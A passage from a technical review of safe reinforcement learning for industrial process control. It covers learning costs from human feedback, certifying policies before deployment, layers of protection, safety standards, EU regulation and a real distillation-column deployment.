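The ordinary model exceeded every cap, as expected from the argument about long tails. Chirra and colleagues' method was so cautious that it achieved little, and Li and colleagues attribute this to its overestimating costs. It had earned about 24.7 on a goal task in Chirra and colleagues' own tests, but those tests provided a label for every step and used a looser cap of 40.

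The dead zone only partly accounts for severity. In the example with 100 runs, the five bad runs would need a learned cost above 19 before the average exceeded zero, so raising their cost from 3 to 4 would still leave the average below zero. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe runs, but not that it makes them proportional to the damage. Matching the share of unsafe runs does not help either, because a run that ends 1 K over the limit counts the same as one that bursts the vessel.

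The labelling also has to continue while the policy trains. When Li and colleagues froze the cost model before training the policy, the true cost exceeded the cap on both tasks they tried (22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push). Their method assumes error-free feedback. They also tested it on simulated driving and a small language model, but not on an industrial process.

A more direct way to learn severity is to ask people for it. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have a person sort runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and state how far apart the groups should be. In simulated robot tasks, their method recovered penalties of different sizes more accurately than earlier methods. Operators could sort batch records into normal, off-specification and near-miss, but they would also have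 to put a number on how much worse a near miss is. Comparisons are attractive mainly because they avoid such numbers.

### PreSa trains the policy without a cost model

Errors in a learned reward and a learned cost can add up over a long run. PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore trains the policy directly on recorded segments. People say which of two segments does the task better and, separately, whether each one is safe. The method scores a segment by how much more likely the policy π is to take its actions than a reference policy that imitates all the data:

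$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad P(\text{label } y) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(y\,[\psi(\sigma) - \bar\psi]\big)$$

Here *y* is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, and $\bar\psi$ is the average score. Training fits the task preferences while requiring the average probability of the correct labels to reach a threshold, such as 0.95. A Lagrange multiplier balances the fit against this requirement. In effect, the policy has to make the actions in safe segments likely and those in unsafe segments unlikely.

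The main tests used 10,000 pairs of segments for each task, with labels computed from the true rewards and costs. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, the average cost was below the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. But on the 21 tasks in the largest group, the overall average was 1.23, because a few policies far exceeded their limits. Imitating whole runs known to be safe did better on that group, with an average cost of 0.75 and a higher reward. That baseline used the true costs to select its runs, but it needs only one correct safe-or-unsafe label per run, which an operator might be able to give.

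Labelling errors made the learned constraint less effective. On one task, the cost rose from 0.09 with perfect safety labels to 0.92 when 20% were wrong and 1.49 when 30% were. Using more comparisons lowered the cost, but the gain was small beyond 2,000 pairs. Across eight tasks, the average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 10,000.

People labelled the data for two simulated driving tasks and then judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for a method that learns separate reward and cost models. A policy trained on one overall preference, covering both task and safety, was rated safe in 77% of its runs. With 30 runs per task, the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence for asking people about safety separately. PreSa also does not produce a cost function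 that an engineer could inspect or use in a safety filter.

### Emergency stops and takeovers

If an operator stops the reactor at 325.5 K because the temperature is climbing fast, a cost model that observes only temperature will learn that 325.5 K is unsafe. The model needs the rate of change, and ideally the amount of unreacted material, to learn what the operator was reacting to. Stopping the reactor also prevents anyone from seeing whether the stop was necessary. Automatic trips add little information because their set points are already documented. An uninterrupted run doesn't prove that the process was safe, because the operator may have missed the danger.

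A takeover contains more information than a stop, because the operator also shows a better action. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, used takeovers to train a real robot arm. Whenever the person overrode the arm, the software stored the human action $a_p$ as preferred and the policy's proposal $a_w$ as rejected. Training then added the following term to the usual objective:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

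Minimizing this moves the policy's current action $\tilde a$ towards the human action and away from the rejected one. The state-dependent weight β(*s*) lies between 0 and 1. In states where people intervened, training sets it according to how much higher the predicted task reward is for the human action than for the policy's own.

| Success without human help | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
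|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| Best of five other methods | 100% | 46% | 66% |

When the person steered the arm away from danger but not towards the goal, success on the sandbag task fell to 52%. Success for a rival method that imitates the person's actions fell from 66% to 30%. This is encouraging for industrial plants, where operators often respond to trouble by first moving the plant to a safe condition rather than the best one.

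However, Mo and colleagues measured success, time and the rate of interventions, not violations, and OHP-RL learns no explicit constraint. Its weight on the human preference, β, could even work against safety, because the target for β falls as the predicted value of the policy's action rises relative to that of the human action. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so a dangerous shortcut that succeeds earns the full reward. If the predicted value is 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the human action, the target for β is 0.38, compared with 0.62 if the values are reversed.

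### Demonstrations that never cross the limit

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover a plant's limits from years of records of operators who stayed within them. It infers a constraint where the operators passed up reward they could easily have collected. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this inference normally assumes the reward is known.

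Records from a cautiously run plant contain the least information about where the danger begins. Suppose a reactor's true temperature limit is 327 K and its profit rises with temperature up to 330 K, but operators keep a margin and never go above 325 K. The method can then infer a limit of about 325 K. If profit instead peaks at 323 K, operators would stay there with or without a limit, so any limit above 323 K fits the records equally well.

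The problem gets worse if the reward is also unknown, because various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations (*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Operators who avoid 326 K, for example, may be protecting the vessel or the product. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) work with the whole set of feasible constraints and plan exploration to reduce the error in the estimated costs. Exploring on a real plant would bring back the risks that using records was meant to avoid.

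*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with ideal data, the method recovers not the limit itself but all the states from which failure is inevitable, including those where it has already happened. A careful operator avoids running the reactor at 326 K with a lot of unreacted material just as firmly as running it at 328 K. The learned constraint is useful for a filter on the same plant because it marks the edge of the viability kernel. On a reactor with weaker cooling, though, the same constraint would permit some states from which failure is inevitable.

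### What the HC-RLHF test guarantees

Once engineers have a cost model, they can test a finished policy against it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this for language models with a method called HC-RLHF. They set part of the data aside and train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost constraint. They then run the trained model on the *m* cases they set aside and calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

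$$U = \bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

$\bar C$ is the measured average, *s* the standard deviation and *t* a value from Student's *t* distribution. If the bound *U* is at most zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old model. With an average of −0.2, a standard deviation of 3 and δ = 0.1, 100 cases give a bound of +0.19, so the model fails. If 1,000 cases gave the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be −0.08 and the model would pass.

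The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' requests do not change after training. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, no returned model failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%.

However, both the theorem and the 30 trials use the learned cost. In the example with 100 runs, the learned average was −0.8 although the true damage was twice the cap. A test on 1,000 such runs would give a bound of about −0.76, which passes comfortably, and more data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. A cost model that has no information about unreacted material can likewise give a low cost to a reactor that is about to run away. The zero point is also doubtful because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons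 alone, which fix the zero of a cost no better than that of a reward. A constant shift in the costs could therefore turn a pass into a failure.

The statistical test could be useful in a plant if it used a measured quantity, such as the number of steps above 327 K. It would then not depend on the cost model, but it would still bound only an average, and only under conditions like those of the test.

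### Preference-based tuning in process control

All of these methods were developed on robots, simulated vehicles or language models. The closest work in process control uses preferences to tune MPC. One of the two case studies in *Preference-based MPC calibration* (2020) is a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The paper's first author played the operator and compared results using a scoring rule she kept in her head. The software tried ten random settings, then used her answers to propose new ones, up to 50 tests. This shows that the procedure needs few tests, but the only judge was a researcher evaluating her own method, so it still needs a trial with plant operators.

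*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* reports a test on three simulated masses joined by springs, in which a formula replaced the human judge. An objective learned from 20 comparisons gave an average control cost 36% above that of the true objective, and 1,000 comparisons reduced the gap to 1%. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* proposes two ways of choosing more informative comparisons so that fewer are needed. Neither paper's method learns the constraints, and a learned objective does not in general guarantee that the controller is stable.

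*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) learns a constraint from human judgement. Besides comparing results, a person reports whether each tested setting was feasible and satisfactory, and the software learns the probability that an untested one will be. The constraint applies to the controller's settings, not the plant's state. Because the software learns which settings make the loop unstable by testing some that do, early tests for a reactor should be run in a simulator.

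## What is needed before a learned controller runs a real plant?

Simulated tests show how a policy behaves only under the simulated conditions. A real plant will eventually depart from those conditions because feeds vary, sensors drift and equipment wears out. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. Before a policy controls the plant, the owner needs evidence of how it behaves under such a shift, and protection that still works if that evidence is wrong.

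### A feed hotter than any in training

In another PC-Gym test, Bloor and colleagues varied the temperature of the feed entering the stirred-tank reactor. The controller had to hold the reactor at 340 K, and the 327 K limit did not apply. The feed was normally at 350 K, but for the middle third of each training run it jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K.

Bloor and colleagues trained two policies, each with a different standard algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a reward for varying the policy's actions, while deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a single action for each state. They then raised the feed temperature to 375 K, five kelvins above the training range. The SAC policy overreacted and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. The DDPG policy acted more cautiously and handled the change better.

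| Policy | Gap to ideal controller, feeds from the training range | Gap with a 375 K feed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 77 | 525 |
| DDPG | 139 | 408 |

A smaller gap to the ideal controller, MPC with a perfect model, is better. The policy with the better score on the training range caused the spike, so an engineer choosing by that score would have installed it.

Some of the increase reflects a larger disturbance. If a controller's error grew in proportion to the change in feed temperature, its squared error at 375 K would be about 4.7 times the average for the training range. DDPG's gap grew by a factor of 2.9 and SAC's by 6.9. The comparison is rough because it uses only one policy per algorithm and one feed temperature outside the training range, but it suggests that the SAC policy responded badly to an input it wasn't trained on.

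A simple check could have caught this case, because the feed temperature is one of the policy's inputs. Software could compare each reading with the training range and return control to a conventional controller when a reading falls outside it. That check would miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings, such as a hot feed arriving while the tank holds a lot of unreacted material. It would also miss changes in anything the plant doesn't measure.

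### When the measurements are wrong

Suppose the reactor's thermometer drifts until it reads 2 K too low. When the thermometer reads 326 K, the reactor is at 328 K, over its limit, but the plant's records show no violation. A safety filter that uses the same thermometer also accepts the policy's action. The drift reduces the 3.6 K back-off calculated earlier for this reactor to 1.6 K. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of runs that exceed the limit rises from 1% to about 97%.

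Wear changes the plant. A dirty cooling coil removes less heat, so the viability kernel shrinks while the policy continues to act as if the coil were clean. A sticking valve doesn't respond to small commands, so the policy increases the command until the valve jumps and moves too far.

A failed transmitter or an intruder can also send the controller a steady reading of 324 K whatever the reactor's actual temperature, so the plant needs a second source of information. The US and Australian cyber security agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors and against what they can see or feel (CISA and ASD's ACSC, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*).

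Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested how well different controllers withstand such problems. They used two simulations. One is a papermaking machine with sensor noise, delays and drift. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 built-in disturbances, to which they added noise and sticking valves. Each test scenario received the score

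$$f = 1 - \Big(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\Big)$$

where *v* is the violation rate, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios.

| Controller | Share of deployed controllers that were unsafe |
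|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, no constraints | 29.4% |
| Lagrangian training | 14.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 12.8% |
| Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy | 10.6% |
| PID | 22.3% |
| MPC | 18.7% |
| Robust MPC, which allows for model error | 11.2% |

Safety training more than halved the failures, but the best method still left roughly one policy in nine unsafe. The safety standard is also fairly lenient. A papermaking run lasts 480 minutes, and 48 minutes outside the limits would account for only 0.05 of the 0.2 that a run may lose. This leniency may suit papermaking, where the limits concern the paper's weight and moisture, but it would not suit a vessel's temperature limit.

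### How DEPLOY-RL approves or rejects a policy

Jang and colleagues' method tests an already trained policy to decide whether to deploy it. The engineer first writes a *deployment contract*, which states how likely each operating condition is, what failure rate is tolerable, and which conventional controller takes over if the policy is not approved.

The method then looks for the conditions in which the policy begins to fail. A Gaussian process predicts the score for every combination of noise, delay and drift, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The next simulation uses the combination *x* with the highest value of

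$$-\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term favours scenarios close to the pass mark, and the second favours uncertain ones. The third, $w(x)$, favours scenarios that are likely under the contract, so the search does not run simulations on a boundary that the plant will rarely approach. The search took an average of 152 simulations per policy, compared with 185 for a similar method that ignores the contract.

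A small neural network, the certifier, turns the results into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. The certifier can be wrong, so a further step called *conformal calibration* uses its past errors to set a margin. Jang and colleagues took 500 other policies, ran each in fresh scenarios drawn from the contract, and labelled it safe or unsafe. A safe policy gets an error score of 0 and an unsafe one gets $1-\hat p$, which is large if the certifier underestimated the danger. The margin *q* is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, roughly the 90th percentile. The decision is then:

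- *Deploy* if $\hat p + q$ is at most 0.05.
- *Reject* if $\hat p$ is above 0.05.
- *Abstain* otherwise, and run the plant with the conventional controller.

Suppose 100 of the 500 policies are unsafe, and the certifier gives 60 of them a risk of 0.98 but underestimates the risk of the other 40. The 451st score is then 0.02. A new policy with a predicted risk of 0.01 passes, one with 0.04 leads to abstention, and one with 0.2 fails. If the certifier had instead given those 60 policies a risk of 0.5, the margin would be 0.5 and no policy could pass.

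An unsafe policy is approved only if its predicted risk is at most 0.05, which makes its error score at least 0.95, well above *q*. If the new policy is comparable to the 500, the probability that its score exceeds *q* is at most 10%, so the probability that it is both unsafe and approved is also at most 10%. This is weaker than a guarantee that at most 10% of approved policies are unsafe. If the method approved half of all policies, a fifth of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

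In the tests, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method in the main comparison. The method approved or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. When Jang and colleagues adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies, the difference was smaller, with 4.8% of approved policies unsafe against 7.2% for the closest competitor.

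### What the guarantee takes for granted

The 10% bound applies only to the operating conditions in the contract. When the real conditions differed from those in the contract by 10%, unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% difference, they reached 19.4%, almost twice the bound. Regular recalibration brought them down to 9.2%. An engineer writing a contract for a new process has to estimate how often each fault will occur, and could easily be wrong by that much.

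The mix of conditions in the contract also affects what counts as safe. Jang and colleagues used 70% normal conditions and 30% stress scenarios. A policy that never fails in normal conditions can therefore fail one in six stress scenarios and still meet the 5% limit. For a safety case, I would want a separate limit for the stress scenarios.

It is just as important that the new policy be comparable to the calibration policies. The 500 calibration policies came from 18 training settings, each repeated with about 28 random seeds, and the proof assumes that the new policy is another draw from the same pool. However, an engineer usually trains many policies and submits the one with the highest return, which that policy may have achieved by running closer to the limits. Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that break the guarantee. One remedy would be to select the calibration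 policies in the same way, but choosing the best of 25 for each of the 500 would take 12,500 training runs.

All of this testing took place in simulators. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in *shadow mode*, in which it computes actions from live measurements but doesn't send them to the valves. Shadow mode can reveal strange decisions and unfamiliar inputs, but not how the plant would have responded, because another controller is choosing the actions. Abstaining also carries risk, since the fallback was a version of robust MPC, and 11.2% of robust MPC controllers were unsafe by the same standard.

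### Layers of protection

Even a much better certificate would leave some risk, so process plants put several layers of protection between a disturbance and an accident. For the stirred-tank reactor they might be:

| Layer | Action |
|---|---|
| Basic control | Keeps the temperature between 321 and 327 K |
| Alarm | Sounds at 327 K, so that an operator can intervene |
| Safety instrumented system | Stops the feed and starts emergency cooling at 332 K, using its own thermometer, logic and valves |
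| Relief device | Opens at a set pressure and vents the vessel |

A learned policy and its safety filter belong in the first layer. The filter usually shares the policy's measurements and often its computer, so a single fault can disable both. A safety instrumented system performs much narrower tasks. Wolters Kluwer's *Functional safety* defines each of the system's functions as a specific action that responds to a defined hazard, brings equipment to a safe state and reduces risk by a defined amount.

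Suppose basic control lets the temperature run away once in ten years. Operators miss one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system and the relief device each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the vessel ruptures with a probability per year of

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. A learned controller that caused a runaway every month would make this 120 times as high, about one in 8,000, although every other layer worked as well as before. The shutdown system does not make the quality of the controller irrelevant.

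Independence between the protections matters even more. If the once-in-ten-years runaway starts because the controller's thermometer fails and reads low, and the alarm and shutdown system use the same thermometer, neither will respond. Only the relief device is left, and the annual probability rises to one in 1,000.

The shutdown system must also act early enough. If the reactor has already left its viability kernel, stopping the feed at 332 K could be too late. Engineers normally set the trip point for the plant's usual operation. A learned policy may run the reactor in states that human operators avoided, so engineers need to check the trip point again before installing the policy.

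A learned policy would be hard to justify as the shutdown system itself. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that it fails in at most one emergency in 100, engineers would need to see it handle about 300 in a row correctly. Those tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and unlike most of the training data. A shutdown system made of a thermometer, a fixed threshold and a valve has few ways to fail, and engineers can estimate how often each occurs.

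### Standards for safety functions and AI

The main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2016) covers their specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance. The set of documents that IEC (2026) lists still contains this 2016 edition of the main part, with an amendment from 2017. A third edition is under consideration, according to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61511?*

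IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508, a more general standard that is closer to a revision that mentions AI. The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, but it was still in development, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

The new edition relies on a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report was published. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into class II or III. According to the report, some safety standards explicitly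 forbid AI.

A second scale describes how a plant uses the AI. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B it only helps to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separate enough to have no effect. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A reactor's learned controller fits that description because poor control leads to more shutdowns. A policy in the basic control layer is therefore still within the scope of functional safety.

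In the report's example table, training has to finish before use at levels A to C, and only level D allows learning during operation. A reactor controller that keeps updating itself would need strict limits on its behaviour to qualify for level D, and I doubt that many could qualify while still controlling something important.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to a BSI notice. The first part of that specification also covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the arrangement most relevant here (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). For now, a plant owner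 has a clear standard for the shutdown system but much less guidance on the learned controller it protects against.

### Government guidance and European law

On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced principles from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to test the system away from production first.

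A human cannot usefully approve an action every 25 seconds. A more realistic version of this advice for a reactor would let the policy act alone within a narrow range and require a person's approval to go beyond it. The agencies suggest a similar approach for AI that updates control logic, in which safety thresholds or alternative sensors trigger human intervention. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment manually, which would make manual control a weaker fallback.

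The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It also moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

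The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek expects the Commission to add AI requirements to it through further legislation (*The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*). The regulation covers software that acts as a safety component, and how self-evolving systems are treated is central to the new arrangement (IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*). A learned shutdown function in a machine would therefore raise legal questions that a learned controller backed by a conventional shutdown system might avoid.

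Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change, arguing that AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did, and that its failure can kill. Supporters reasonably want to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, but the result for workers depends on how strict the additional requirements turn out to be.

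### Four years on a distillation column

Learned policies still seldom control plants directly. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) says direct control is rarely acceptable in safety-critical plants. More often, the policy adjusts a PID controller's settings or works alongside MPC. Cooling systems, such as those in the DeepMind and Google trials, have been an early exception.

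The best-documented case in a chemical plant is an ENEOS Materials distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The plant's staff had tried to automate this with conventional control and failed.

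Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, trained a policy on a simulator built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the steps that followed. Engineers reviewed the policy's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its actions or the energy benefit was unclear. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months, manually entering the ones they accepted, before the policy was allowed to control the valves directly.

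Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules outside the policy limited what it could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remained active. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to conventional operation.

The policy first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then stayed stable for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, it keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff hope to reduce this to 2%.

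This is strong evidence that a learned policy can run a real process for years, but it comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The steam saving is relative to manual operation, so it does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of simply automating the valves. The published results also omit the figures most relevant to safety: how often the level left its band, how often the fixed rules overrode the policy, and how many alarms and shutdowns occurred.

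The evidence on distribution shift is mixed too. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after maintenance had modified the plant, but later wrote that a new version replaced the old one after a shutdown in spring 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. An engineer would need to check this before using them to judge whether a policy still works after equipment changes.

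By the staff's own account, operators phoned a manager several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An override works only if operators feel free to use it without asking. Returning to conventional operation also requires operators to adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes, a skill they may lose after four years without practice.

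ENEOS Materials' staff would like to use the method next in the downstream polymerization plant, which they expect to be difficult. Polymerization gives off heat, and unreacted material can build up, so a bad decision could do more harm there than an unsteady liquid level. The same staged introduction would make sense, but the safety systems would need a new analysis to cover these hazards, even though the column has run well for four years.
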